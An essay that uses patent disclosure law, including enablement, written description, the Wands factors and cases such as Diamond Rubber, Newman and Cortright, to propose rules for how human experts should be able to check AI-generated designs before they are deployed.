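# Patent disclosure rules as a model for making AI-generated designs checkable by human experts

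## What patent law makes an inventor disclose

Patent disclosure rules set out what an inventor must tell the public in return for a patent. The United States has had them since 1790, and patent systems around the world now have some version of them. Mainly, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for another competent person in the field to make and use it.

AI systems may have created a second use for these rules. An AI-generated design is a technical solution, such as a circuit, molecule, structure or program, whose decisive features came from an AI system. It may pass every test its supplier ran yet come with no explanation of how it works or where it stops working. An expert then has to decide whether people may use it, and can check only what comes with it, which might be a drawing file alone, the file with some test results, or a full explanation. How much the expert should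 receive is similar to a question that patent offices and courts have argued over for two centuries, though for a different purpose.

### The patent bargain

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) defines a patent in *What is a patent?* as a right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for public disclosure. The USPTO says the term generally lasts 20 years from the application date.

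Lawyers describe a patent as a bargain in which the inventor brings new technology into the public domain by disclosing it and receives temporary protection from competitors. Justice Neil Gorsuch set out these terms for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023), a dispute between two makers of cholesterol drugs. The Patent Act of 1790 already offered a monopoly of up to fourteen years to applicants who deposited with the Secretary of State a specification detailed enough "to enable a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make the invention. Gorsuch also quoted an 1813 opinion by Justice Joseph Story, who thought that a description too obscure to follow amounted to "defrauding the public" of the disclosure it was due in return for the monopoly.

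Seymore (2019) points out in *Patenting the Unexplained* that anyone can read and learn from an invention's technical details as soon as the patent document is published, but can make the invention without a licence only after the patent expires. Early disclosure matters most for inventions that a competitor cannot work out by taking the product apart, such as complex molecules and industrial processes. Without a patent system, their inventors could keep them as trade secrets, potentially forever. Many AI-generated designs are likely to be of this kind, since a person may learn very little from examining the finished product.

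Seymore records a long-running disagreement among legal scholars about how much real patents teach. Jeanne Fromer has catalogued the benefits of disclosure, including the prevention of duplicated research, while Mark Lemley found that scientists in most industries learn from other sources. Timothy Holbrook noted that applicants have reasons to disclose just enough to satisfy the statute and keep the rest as a trade secret. These are reasons to be cautious about treating existing patents as models of good explanation. They are less of an objection to borrowing the legal tests, which exist because applicants behave this way.

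### The document and the tests

A patent's specification describes the invention in text and drawings. Its claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Most disputes about disclosure arise because the inventor has claimed more than the specification supports.

Examiners and judges ask whether the skilled person could follow a specification, not whether they can follow it themselves. The skilled person is an imagined reader with ordinary knowledge of the field, whom Seymore compares to the reasonably prudent person in accident law. An inventor can leave out the basics that the skilled person already knows, so a specification for a new engine does not have to explain what a piston is.

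Section 112(a) of the US patent statute, which the USPTO's *Rejections Under 35 U.S.C. 112(a)* reproduces in full, requires the specification to describe the invention and how to make and use it "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a skilled person to make and use it. Inventors must also disclose the best mode, meaning the best way they have in mind of carrying out the invention.

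The European Patent Convention (EPC) requires a patent application to describe the invention in a way that is "sufficiently clear and complete for it to be carried out" by a skilled person (European Patent Office, *Article 83 Disclosure of the invention*). Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal (2025) trace the general duty to disclose to Article 29 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in *The AI black box issue and patent disclosure*.

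American courts read two separate tests into section 112(a). Enablement requires the specification to let a skilled person make and use the claimed invention without undue experimentation, which means more trial and error than the law expects of such a person. Written description requires the specification to show that the inventor actually had the claimed invention, a condition usually called "possession."

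The invention in *Gentry Gallery v. Berkline*, a 1998 case summarised in the USPTO's *Guidelines for the Examination of Patent Applications*, was a sectional sofa with a console and controls for its reclining seats. The specification gave one place for the controls and treated it, in the words of a later judgment, as "the only possible location." The applicant then deleted the location from the claims, which broadened them to cover sofas with the controls elsewhere. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held the broadened claims invalid for lack of written description.

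Enablement would have been an easier test for this patent. A furniture maker could build the sofa from drawings of the frame and the mechanism, and could presumably move the controls to an armrest without much trouble. The specification would fail that test only if it left out something the furniture maker could not reasonably supply, such as the workings of a new type of hinge. The broader claims failed because nothing in the document showed that the inventor had thought of putting the controls anywhere else, and a furniture maker's ability to build such a sofa from the description does not prove that the inventor invented it.

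Sufficiency of disclosure, the test under Article 83, is the European counterpart of enablement. The European Patent Office's *Sufficiency of disclosure* explains that the application must disclose at least one way of carrying out the invention, but that one way is enough only if it allows a skilled person to perform the invention across the whole range claimed. An application claiming many sofas could therefore describe how to build just one, provided that a furniture maker could work out from it how to build all the others. Article 83 itself does not mention possession.

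The line between the two American tests, enablement and written description, is less clear than the sofa example makes it seem. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, count it among the fundamental questions that remain unresolved, and find few clear answers in the Federal Circuit's decisions. They also worry that people using generative AI will learn to obtain patents on things they did not really invent. Enablement is more obviously useful to someone checking an AI-generated design, because it concerns what the reader can do with the document. But the idea behind written description is useful too, because it would stop a supplier from presenting one worked-out design as a whole family of designs.

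### Granting a patent and permitting use

According to the USPTO, a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others, and the owner's own freedom to make, use or sell the invention depends on other people's patents and on the rest of the law. The inventor of a new drug can therefore hold a valid patent on it and still have no right to sell it.

A patent examiner therefore never has to decide whether anyone should use the thing described, which is the question a deployment rule, a rule on when a design may go into service, has to settle. The table compares the two tasks. The right-hand column describes what a deployment rule would need only in general terms, because the details would vary with the kind of design.

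| | Granting a patent | Permitting deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reward inventors for adding to public knowledge | To keep unsafe or unreliable designs out of use |
| Author of the disclosure | An applicant, who gains by claiming much and revealing little | The supplier of the design, who may not understand it, or the AI system itself |
| Reader | An examiner or judge, standing in for the imagined skilled person | A real expert, who answers for the decision |
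| Timing | The disclosure must be adequate on the filing date | The evidence must be adequate before use, and again when conditions change |
| Burden of proof | The examiner must first give reasons for doubt | The supplier must first give reasons for confidence |
| Cost of an error | An undeserved monopoly or a lost reward | Injury or damage, or the loss of a useful design |

The difference in timing comes from the purpose of the patent system. According to the USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of its examiners' manual, a later publication cannot fix a disclosure that was inadequate when filed. The applicant may submit later experiments to show that the invention works, but those experiments must have used the guidance in the original document and what skilled people already knew. This rule prevents applicants from claiming an invention first and working it out afterwards. An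 expert deciding whether to install a machine part has no reason to be so strict about dates, because a failure in service last week matters regardless of what was known when the supplier sent the file.

The burden of proof is a bigger obstacle to copying the patent rules directly. Examiners must accept an applicant's statements about how to make and use the invention unless they have a reason to doubt them, which they must explain. The applicant has to produce evidence only after that explanation, and the evidence need only persuade a skilled person that the document more likely than not enables the invention. Once the office grants a patent, the law presumes it valid.

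This makes some sense for patents, because a competitor who loses money to a bad patent has every incentive to challenge it in court, and a federal court can overturn the office's decision. A structure's collapse, however, cannot be reversed. If a deployment rule presumed that disclosures were accurate, a design could go into service simply because its reviewer had found nothing wrong with it. A reviewer may well find nothing wrong with an unfamiliar kind of design because they do not know where to look.

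### Reproduction, understanding and safety

An expert could ask at least three questions about a design: whether somebody else can reproduce it, whether anyone understands why it works, and whether it is safe to use. People often confuse these questions, and calling a design "well documented" can mean that it is reproducible, understood, or safe.

A workshop can make identical copies of a metal pump bracket shaped by an optimisation program if it has the drawing file, the alloy and the printer settings. An engineer examining a copy may have no idea why the program put a curved rib on the left side, or what would happen without it. Neither the workshop nor the engineer can tell from this information alone whether the bracket will survive ten winters of vibration outdoors.

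Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The engineer might work out what every rib does and still approve a bracket that cracks, because the supplier never mentioned how cold the site gets. Long testing could give good grounds for trusting a bracket that nobody can explain. Someone can also understand an invention and be unable to reproduce it. The USPTO gives the example of biological inventions that depend on a particular strain of microorganism, which other people might obtain only after extensive screening.

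Patent law mainly tests whether an invention can be reproduced. Enablement and sufficiency both concern whether a skilled reader could make and use it. The inventor does not have to know why it works, and nobody needs to have built it yet. In *Gould v. Quigg*, a 1987 case that the USPTO cites, nobody had built the light amplifier in question when the inventor applied for a patent. The court held that this alone was not enough to reject the application.

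Patent law requires inventors to show very little about safety. Under the manual, an applicant "need not demonstrate that the invention is completely safe." The inventor also does not have to describe a perfected, market-ready product unless the claim requires one. In *Scott v. Finney*, a 1994 case about a prosthetic device, the Federal Circuit left testing for full safety and effectiveness to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States. The manual accordingly distinguishes the FDA's reasons for approving a clinical trial from an examiner's reasons for accepting a disclosure.

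Being able to reproduce a design is still useful for a safety check, because an independent laboratory that cannot make a bracket cannot repeat the supplier's tests on it or try variants. But a recipe does not provide legibility, the degree to which a human expert can follow a design and correctly check it from the material supplied. A file with a hundred thousand exact coordinates may be a perfect recipe and still be nearly useless to a person looking for a mistake.

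### Existing laws and proposals

No law or published proposal appears to use patent disclosure rules to decide whether an AI-generated design can be put into service. This is hard to confirm, because relevant work could exist in patent law, product safety or AI regulation, but the most similar proposals have a different aim.

Most of them would change what applicants must disclose to obtain a patent. Tabrez Ebrahim's *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure* argues for an enhanced disclosure requirement, on the ground that AI-generated output is inherently hard to scrutinise and that an examiner may not even know that an applicant used AI. Bonadio and colleagues review several more specific ideas:

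- a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model produces the claimed results, without revealing the model
- detailed development logs, which independent auditors would inspect in confidence
- simplified models and similar techniques for explaining an AI system's behaviour
- a confidential deposit of training data, model weights or a working copy of the system.

The audit proposal comes closest to a deployment check because it would include risk assessment and possibly continuous monitoring. But it borrows from AI regulation to improve patent law, and doesn't use patent law to decide which designs people may deploy.

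Bonadio and colleagues limit their proposals largely to inventions that people made with AI assistance, because patent offices in several jurisdictions have refused applications that named an AI system as the inventor. Designs with the least human input may therefore never reach a patent examiner, although an outside check seems most valuable for them.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the timing a deployment rule would need. Its Article 11 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation before they place a system on the market, as *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) noted while the Act was still a draft. An earlier paper, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), found that the draft's list of required information included "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms." But the documents cover the AI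 system, not the things it designs, so a manufacturer could have a complete file on the program that shaped the pump bracket and no explanation of the bracket itself.

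## Whether the explanation must say why a design works

Anyone writing a disclosure standard for AI-generated designs must first decide whether to require a recipe or a mechanistic account. A recipe gives instructions for making and using the design. A mechanistic account also explains how and why the design works. For the pump bracket, that would include what the curved rib does and what would happen without it.

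Patent law requires inventors to explain how to make and use an invention, but not why it works. American courts have not required inventors to know why since at least 1887, when the Supreme Court decided a case about driven wells that Seymore cites. Three later cases explain how the rule works and what its limits are.

### A tyre, a generator and an ointment

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911) concerned a rubber tyre for wagons and carriages that Arthur Grant had patented in 1896. Two wires, without cement, held the tyre in a metal channel with sloping sides. According to the patent's owners, a sideways blow could tip the tyre slightly out of the channel, and it would then drop back into place. The company accused of copying the tyre called this movement "a myth and a fallacy." It added that the patent did not mention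 the movement and that Grant had not known about it.

The Court upheld the patent. It held that an inventor may be "baldly empirical" and does not have to understand the scientific principles behind the invention. But the inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for skilled people to put it into practice, without leaving them "a puzzle" to solve by more experiments.

By 1911 the tyre was almost universally accepted, yet two federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether it tipped. The Supreme Court decided that it did, partly because of what the justices saw at oral argument. The justices also found it "difficult to suppose" that someone could contrive a successful device without understanding how it operated, and agreed with the lower court that Grant must have studied the problem carefully.

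The Court excused inventors from explaining their inventions in a case where it thought the inventor probably could have done so. That assumption is much weaker for AI-generated designs. An optimisation program can try millions of shapes and keep whichever scores best without anyone needing to know why that shape did better, so a working design is no longer good evidence that somebody understands it.

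In the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), Joseph Newman wanted a patent on a machine that supposedly gave out more energy than it took in. He attributed the surplus to "gyroscopic type energy particles" in atoms. The Patent Office rejected the application because perpetual motion is impossible. The trial court asked a special master to examine the evidence. He found nothing to support the theory but considered the evidence for the surplus "overwhelming." That evidence included several reports of tests at universities and elsewhere. The master concluded that Newman should have the patent if the application met the other legal requirements.

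The trial court ordered the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, to test the machine. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, compared the power drawn from a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries with the power delivered to a resistor. They measured both in at least two ways because the current came in sharp pulses that many instruments cannot measure correctly. Such measurement errors may be why earlier testers had seen a surplus. The machine used more power than it delivered in every condition they tried, and the Federal Circuit put its efficiency at 27 to 77 percent.

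Newman lost because the machine did not do what his application said it did. Nobody had asked the Bureau to examine his theory, and it did not need to, because a patent on a machine that really produced surplus energy would not have required a correct theory.

The Federal Circuit's *In Re Joyce A. Cortright* (1999) dealt with an attempt to patent the use of Bag Balm, an ointment for softening cow udders, as a treatment for baldness. One claim covered rubbing it into the scalp to restore hair growth. In the specification, Cortright gave a dose of about one teaspoon a day and wrote that results could be expected in about a month. The court held that this was enough. Quoting *Newman*, it said that inventors do not have to correctly explain why an invention works, or even know why.

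Another of Cortright's claims said that the active ingredient worked by reaching the papilla, at the base of the hair follicle, and offsetting the effects of low levels of a male hormone. The court rejected this claim because Cortright had only surmised that this happened, and the specification did not report that anyone had observed it.

Cortright could therefore patent the treatment without explaining why it worked, but needed evidence to patent the explanation. A rule for AI-generated designs should keep this distinction, because an AI system can easily produce a fluent explanation of why a design works. Suppliers who want credit for such an explanation should have to provide observations that support it.

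### Seymore's proposal to reward explanations

Seymore, a professor of law and chemistry, argues that these rules produce patents that teach too little. The problem is more serious for some inventions than for others. Seymore calls an invention transparent if a skilled person who sees it can readily make, use and understand it. A paper clip is transparent, because anyone who wants to know more about how it grips can look up springs in a physics textbook.

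An invention is opaque if a skilled person cannot tell how it works by looking at it, and would find it difficult or impossible to find out by taking it apart. Many drugs and industrial processes are opaque. Cortright's patent names the active ingredient in Bag Balm but offers only a guess about how it makes hair grow, so a reader who wants to know has to run experiments.

A product such as the pump bracket or a microwave chip with an AI-generated layout can be easy to copy even when it is hard to understand why it works.

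Seymore argues that courts could not get better explanations by enforcing enablement more strictly, because enablement concerns only how to make and use the invention. A court can ask for more guidance when a field is new or its results are hard to predict, so Cortright might have had to supply more doses, test subjects and recipes for the ointment. None of this would have explained why hair grew. Similarly, if a deployment rule simply asked for more documentation, the reviewer would have more to read but still not know what the rib does.

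Seymore proposes a reward instead. In his hypothetical example, an inventor discovers that penicillin cures stomach ulcers. The inventor knows the right dose and has data from patients, but does not know why the treatment works. The first of three claims in the patent application covers treatment with penicillin, and the second covers treatment with any penam (the group of antibiotics that share penicillin's core structure). The third and broadest covers treatment with any beta-lactam, a family of thousands of compounds that includes the penams.

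An inventor who discloses just the recipe can probably keep only the penicillin claim, because success with one drug gives a skilled person little reason to expect success with the others.

Suppose the inventor then finds that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is involved in the disease, and that penicillin damages it by interfering with how it builds its cell wall. Skilled readers now have a reason to expect related drugs to work the same way. Seymore thinks the inventor could plausibly get the whole penam claim and part of the beta-lactam claim.

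This proposal would keep the existing requirement and let inventors choose whether to explain the mechanism behind a design. Those who did would find it easier to obtain broad claims.

Seymore would also let other people make or use a patented invention to find out how it works, as long as they were on course to publish what they learned. American law now allows very little of this. In a 2002 case against Duke University, the Federal Circuit held that the exception for experiments covers only amusement, idle curiosity and "strictly philosophical inquiry," and excludes research that furthers an institution's legitimate business.

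The reward translates fairly easily into a deployment rule. A supplier with only test results could be allowed to use a bracket at the loads and temperatures it had tested, while a supplier who could also explain why the bracket works could be allowed a wider operating range. The evidence would have to be better than a patent office needs, though, because people can get hurt if the permitted range is too wide.

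### Problems with leaving it to the supplier

Seymore acknowledges that some inventions are hard to explain, and that attempts to explain them may end in "dead ends, mystery, and frustration." This is only a small problem for a voluntary scheme, because an inventor who gives up on explaining the invention can still get a patent in the ordinary way.

Some inventors may also prefer not to learn how their inventions work. Research into how a drug works could reveal that it is unsafe, which could reduce the patent's value or endanger FDA approval. An inventor who already knows the mechanism may want to keep it from competitors, or may worry that a court will use an explanation of it to read the claims narrowly. Seymore would let inventors weigh these risks themselves.

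That is reasonable for patents but a poor way to decide whether people may use a design. A supplier would be free to keep quiet about a known weakness or avoid research likely to find one. A deployment rule should at least require suppliers to disclose what they already know.

An explanation of why a design works can also be wrong. Patent holders can correct honest mistakes through a procedure called reissue, but a court can refuse to enforce a patent if the owner made up a mechanism to get broader claims. Patent law can be fairly lenient about honest mistakes because the instructions still work even if the theory is wrong. For someone checking a design, however, a wrong explanation can be worse than none, because they may trust it and skip the test that would have revealed the fault.

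Someone would also have to check the explanations. Seymore cites an estimate that American examiners have eight to twenty-five hours for each application, and concedes that judging mechanisms would add to their work. Seymore expects the benefits to outweigh this, and thinks examiners know their fields well enough to spot an implausible mechanism. That last view may be optimistic for AI-generated designs unlike anything the expert has seen.

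### The case for asking only for a recipe

The usual defence of the existing rule is that it encourages inventors to file early, so the public learns about inventions sooner. If inventors had to work out the mechanism first, they might file years later or keep the invention secret.

This defence mostly fails when the question is permission to use a design. A supplier cannot get permission while keeping the design secret, and one who needs more time can publish the recipe immediately and seek permission later. The delay may still be harmful, especially if the design is a treatment for a serious disease, but a regulator should weigh that harm against the harm the design might do, and the early publication of technical documents has little bearing on that decision.

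A better defence is that people often find useful things before they understand them, and the real history of ulcer treatment supports it. Researchers first reported successfully treating stomach ulcers with penicillin in 1951, according to sources that Seymore cites. At the time, most scientists believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and that ulcers came from acid brought on by stress or diet. They dismissed antibiotic treatment as quackery. Scientists did not reach a consensus that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers until 1994.

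A reviewer in 1951 who insisted on a plausible mechanism would probably have rejected a treatment that worked, and might have accepted a wrong explanation based on stomach acid because it matched what everyone believed.

Common painkillers also show that a treatment can be useful before anyone knows how it works. Bayer patented aspirin in 1900, and people took it for more than seventy years before John Vane discovered its mechanism. Doctors first used acetaminophen, also called paracetamol, in 1894, and Seymore reports that researchers still had not agreed on how it works. A rule that always required an explanation of the mechanism would have kept aspirin from patients until 1971 and might still be keeping acetaminophen from them.

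Any sensible deployment rule therefore has to allow for designs that nobody can explain. But aspirin is a special case in some ways. Its tablets are practically identical, and people take them in familiar doses for familiar complaints. Millions of people have already tested the usual dose by taking it for headaches. If a new danger were discovered, doctors could change their advice.

Few AI-generated designs will have a record like this when a reviewer first sees them. The pump bracket might go into only a dozen pumps, each in a different climate, and its heaviest load might come once in twenty years. A structural part can also fail suddenly, before anyone can withdraw it.

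Patent offices could ignore these differences because they left safety to bodies such as the FDA. A deployment rule has to cover safety, so it must take the differences into account.

### What an expert gains from knowing why

The main benefit of explaining why a design works is that an expert can then predict what it will do in untested conditions. For example, Seymore quotes an explanation of a paper clip's grip based on Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far the wire is stretched or bent out of its normal position, k is its stiffness, and F is the force with which it pushes back, hence the minus sign. From this, an expert can predict that if a stack of paper opens the clip twice as far, the clip will grip twice as hard.

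Suppose a supplier has tested the clip on stacks of five and ten sheets, and the results fit the formula. Hooke's law applies only up to the wire's elastic limit, beyond which the wire stays bent. A reviewer who knows this can predict how the clip will fail as well as how it will normally behave. They would test thicker stacks until the clip failed to spring back, and would approve it only for stacks well below that thickness. A reviewer who had only the test results might expect the clip to grip a hundred sheets even more firmly.

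Explanations also protect a design from well-meant changes that would damage it. Lawyers for the owners of Grant's tyre told the U.S. Supreme Court that the tyre had to be left uncemented, because a cemented one could not yield to a blow from the side and soon fell apart. A mechanic who had the drawings but did not know this could easily have decided that the tyre was loose and glued it down. Similarly, a fitter who did not know why the bracket had an odd-looking rib might file the rib off to get the bracket past a pipe.

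Newman's machine shows that a well-established explanation can cover devices that nobody has tested. Hebner and colleagues stressed that they had tested only one device. But in a foreword to their report, the Bureau's director, Ernest Ambler, wrote that the Bureau could think of no way to build this or any other device so that it would violate the conservation of energy. Because the tests covered only one device, a statement about every possible device had to rely on the laws of physics.

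Few explanations of an AI-generated design will be that secure. The reviewer should treat a new explanation as a set of predictions and test some of them, preferably in conditions the supplier did not use while developing the design. A wrong explanation may fit all the old results, because the supplier knew those results when writing it.

### A draft rule

Whether a recipe is enough should depend mainly on how well the tests match the intended use, and on whether anyone could stop a failure before it did serious harm. A supplier also shouldn't have to explain a design whose workings are obvious, such as a paper clip.

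The rule below would have let people take aspirin for headaches before Vane discovered how it works. It would let a gardener use the unexplained bracket in a fountain pump after ordinary tests. A hospital could not rely on the same bracket in a pump whose failure would immediately cut off patients' oxygen, unless the supplier could explain why the bracket works or offer other convincing evidence. This is much stricter than patent law and would keep some good designs out of use, most of them one-off designs that are hard to test and explain. That seems acceptable where the alternative is to discover the fault when the design is already in use.

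1. The supplier must always provide a complete recipe, along with everything it knows about why the design works and how it might fail. If it does not know why the design works, it must say so.
2. A recipe is enough if a competent expert can readily see from the design how it works.
3. A recipe is also enough if the supplier has tested copies of the design in the full range of conditions in which people will use it, and if users could detect a failure and stop it before it caused serious harm.
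4. In all other cases the supplier must add a mechanistic account. The account must explain what the decisive features do, predict how the design will behave in conditions the supplier has not tested, and identify the conditions in which it would fail. The reviewer may rely on the account only where observations support it.
5. If nobody can provide such an account, the reviewer may permit use only in the conditions tested. If a failure could cause serious harm before anyone could stop it, the reviewer must refuse permission unless other evidence, such as a formal proof, can take the place of the explanation.

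## Who must be able to follow the explanation, and with how much work

A page of equations might explain a pump bracket's curved rib to a vibration specialist but mean nothing to the hospital engineer who has to approve the bracket. Anyone writing a disclosure standard therefore has to specify who the reader is and how much work that reader should have to do. Under patent law, the reader is the "skilled person", who may have to do some experimentation but not an undue amount.

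### How courts construct the skilled person

Courts define the skilled person using evidence about the field. According to the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they consider the problems people in the field usually face, the existing solutions, the pace of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of the people working in the field. Any of these factors can outweigh the rest in a particular case.

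For the bracket, a court might settle on a mechanical engineer with a degree and a few years' experience of designing metal parts. The specification can then leave out what that engineer already knows, such as how to calculate the load on a bolt. The engineer may not know that a 3D-printed part can be weaker in one direction than another, in which case the specification has to explain it.

Carrying out an invention may take more than one kind of expert. In a 1973 case about fuel injection, the Patent Office's appeal board accepted a disclosure that a computer specialist and a fuel injection specialist could carry out together. This precedent is helpful for AI-generated designs, which may combine fields that few people have studied together. But somebody still has to understand how the parts interact. In *In re Scarbrough* (1974), the applicant named a computer, a timing mechanism and other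 familiar components without explaining how to adapt them to work together, and the court found the disclosure inadequate.

Applicants sometimes try to prove that a disclosure is adequate by finding an expert who can follow it. The USPTO warns examiners that an unusually skilled expert needs less experimentation than the ordinary reader. It also cites a case in which a programmer wrote the necessary program after several meetings with the inventor, who might have supplied information missing from the application. For both reasons, testing the explanation of an AI-generated design on the supplier's own engineer is a poor way to find out whether an ordinary expert could follow it.

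### Counting successes in *Wands*

The leading case on how much work is too much is the Federal Circuit's *In Re Jack R. Wands, Vincent R. Zurawski, Jr., and Hubertj.p. Schoemaker* (1988). The inventors had developed a test for hepatitis B that used antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target. To make the antibodies, they injected mice with a protein from the virus, fused the mice's antibody-producing cells with cancer cells so that the combined cells would keep growing, and screened the resulting cell lines. The claims covered only IgM-class antibodies that bound to the virus protein with at least a stated strength.

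The inventors had tried to fuse cells ten times before they applied. The first four attempts failed, which they blamed on their inexperience. The other six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the protein. The inventors analysed nine of these further and froze the rest. Four of the nine met the claims and three belonged to the wrong class. The last two were IgM, but nobody had measured their binding strength precisely enough to tell whether they met the claims.

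Everyone accepted these facts, but they disagreed about the success rate.

| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Rate | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strongly binding cell line | 4 | 143 | 2.8% | Patent Office |
| A cell line analysed further | 4 | 9 | 44% | The inventors |
| A fusion experiment | 2 | 10 | 20% | Patent Office |
| The whole procedure, from mouse to screened antibody | 3 | 3 | 100% | The court |

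The Federal Circuit ruled for the inventors. The court found that counting the frozen cell lines as failures would be absurd, because an inventor would then seem less reliable with every untested sample they kept. It also thought that people in this field would regard the whole procedure as one experiment, and the inventors had succeeded each time they completed it. Even a success rate of 2.8% would not have decided the case, because the court refused to set a numerical cutoff.

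Judge Pauline Newman dissented in part. She thought that four good antibodies out of 143 did not support claims to the entire class, and noted that nobody had shown that the nine the inventors picked were a random sample. The inventors had replied that they were very unlikely to have picked the only four that worked. If only four of the 143 worked, the probability that nine chosen at random would include all four is (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (143 × 142 × 141 × 140), or about 1 in 130,000. That is strong evidence that more than four worked, but it doesn't show how many more, and the nine came from only two of the fusions.

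AI-generated designs raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a program generates 10,000 brackets, the supplier prints 20 of them, and nine survive a vibration test. The supplier could truthfully report that 45% of the tested brackets passed, and a critic could say that the supplier had shown only 0.09% of the program's designs to work. The reviewer needs to know how many designs the program generated, how many the supplier tested, how the supplier chose them and how many passed. The inventors in *Wands* also reported a successful experiment done after they applied, but did not say how many cell lines they had screened to get that result. The appeal board gave the experiment very little weight, and even the court would have preferred to know the number.

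### The eight factors as questions for a reviewer

The Federal Circuit listed eight factors for deciding whether experimentation is undue. Each can become a question about an AI-generated design.

1. Quantity of experimentation. How many hours and tests will the reader need to reach a decision? The USPTO cites one court that accepted four hours of programming and another that rejected one to two years of it. But a third court did not object to studies that would take six to twelve months and cost about $50,000.
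2. Guidance. Does the file tell the reader where to start and what results to expect? An inventor who claimed a way of mending bones with "sufficient" ultrasound lost because the application did not explain how much was sufficient.
3. Working examples. Which results did somebody measure, and which did a model predict? Patents may include prophetic examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out, but applicants should not write them in the past tense. A supplier should label simulated results just as clearly.
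4. Nature of the invention. What kind of thing is the design, and which specialists does it take to check it?
5. State of the existing art. Which known designs does it resemble, and where does it depart from them? The supplier can be brief about the familiar parts.
6. Skill of people in the field. Could an ordinarily qualified engineer do this check, or only the few people who work on such systems?
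7. Predictability. If the reader changed one feature, could they say beforehand what would happen?
8. Breadth of the claims. How wide an operating range does the supplier want? The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Amgen v. Sanofi* made this factor especially prominent.

Examiners must weigh the factors together and may not reject an application on one factor alone. This lets the same test work for sofas and antibodies, but it also makes the result hard to predict. In *Wands*, the appeal board and the court reached opposite conclusions from identical data, and two reviewers using the questions above could easily do the same. The questions are a good guide to what a file should contain, but a supplier cannot tell from them when it has written enough.

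### Unpredictable designs in predictable fields

Predictability deserves more attention than the other factors because AI-generated designs may not fit the usual categories. Courts generally treat mechanical and electrical inventions as predictable, so one worked example may support a broad claim. They treat most chemical reactions and effects on the body as unpredictable, and usually want more than one example. Seymore has proposed requiring applicants in the unpredictable fields to report actual experimental results.

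A bracket is a mechanical part, so a court would probably start by treating it as part of a predictable field. An engineer can tell that thicker metal will make an ordinary L-shaped bracket stiffer. The same physics applies to the AI-generated bracket, but its ribs may share the load in a way the engineer has never seen. Thickening one rib might move the stress to a thin section elsewhere, or make the bracket vibrate in time with the pump.

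The USPTO defines predictability by whether a skilled person can "readily anticipate the effect of a change." By that definition, the strange bracket is unpredictable, even though most brackets are predictable. Courts also require fuller teaching when a technology is new, because skilled people know little about it beyond what the inventor tells them. That reason applies equally to a new kind of shape in an old field.

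A supplier could reasonably argue that simulation software can predict what the bracket will do even if an engineer can't, provided the software has a good record with similar parts. The argument is weaker when the design departs from those parts, because the software may leave out the effect that matters.

A reviewer can find out whether a design is predictable by writing down how they expect a few changes to affect it, then simulating or testing those changes. If the predictions are mostly wrong, the reviewer should treat the design as unpredictable, whatever its field, and ask for more examples and a fuller explanation.

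### Why suppliers may exaggerate the reader's skill

Patent law also uses the skilled person to decide whether an invention is too obvious to patent, given what was already known. Burk and Lemley (2001) point out in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?* that if the skilled person is assumed to know more, the inventor can disclose less, because that person can fill in more, but the invention is also more likely to be obvious.

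Burk and Lemley illustrate this with software and biotechnology. The Federal Circuit had treated programmers as so capable that inventors could describe what a program should do and leave out the code. In one case it called writing the code "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer." It demanded far more disclosure from biotechnology inventors, while readily finding that their inventions were not obvious. Burk and Lemley agree that the standard should vary with the skill in each field, but think the court relied on outdated ideas about both fields. They consider it unrealistic to expect an ordinary programmer to reconstruct any program from a statement of its purpose.

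The link with obviousness gives patent applicants a reason to describe the reader's skill honestly. An applicant who says that any competent engineer could supply the missing details helps a rival argue that the invention was obvious. A supplier seeking permission to use a design has no such worry, because a design doesn't have to be original to be safe. The supplier would gain by overstating the reader's skill and leaving out the difficult parts. A deployment rule should therefore set the reader's level of skill before the supplier submits anything.

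### Whether the skilled person has AI tools, or is one

In its 2024 request for comments, the USPTO asked whether the "skilled person" has to be human, how to determine which AI tools are in common use, and how those tools affect the *Wands* factors. In an earlier consultation, some respondents thought AI could not affect the standard because a machine is not a person. Others expected widely available AI to raise the level of ordinary skill, as earlier technologies had, and some cautioned that AI had not yet reached every field.

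Giving the skilled person AI tools is different from replacing that person with a machine. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, discusses a human who asks a language model for solutions at one defined stage of the obviousness test. Kahwaji's *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System* (2025) describes more radical proposals by Ryan Abbott and Daniele Fabris to make a machine the benchmark for obviousness. The law firm Volpe Koenig extends the idea to disclosure in *Artificial Ingenuity*. It argues that an AI system could judge whether a specification contains enough detail to reproduce an invention, and would do so more consistently than people.

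Patent offices have not gone this far. Gierse and colleagues wrote that, as of fall 2025, the prevailing view was that the European Patent Office's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. They cite two decisions in which the office's appeal boards held that a language model's output does not represent a skilled person's understanding. One, according to Kangxin's *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art*, concerned the meaning of a technical term in a claim, so it did not settle how much an inventor must disclose.

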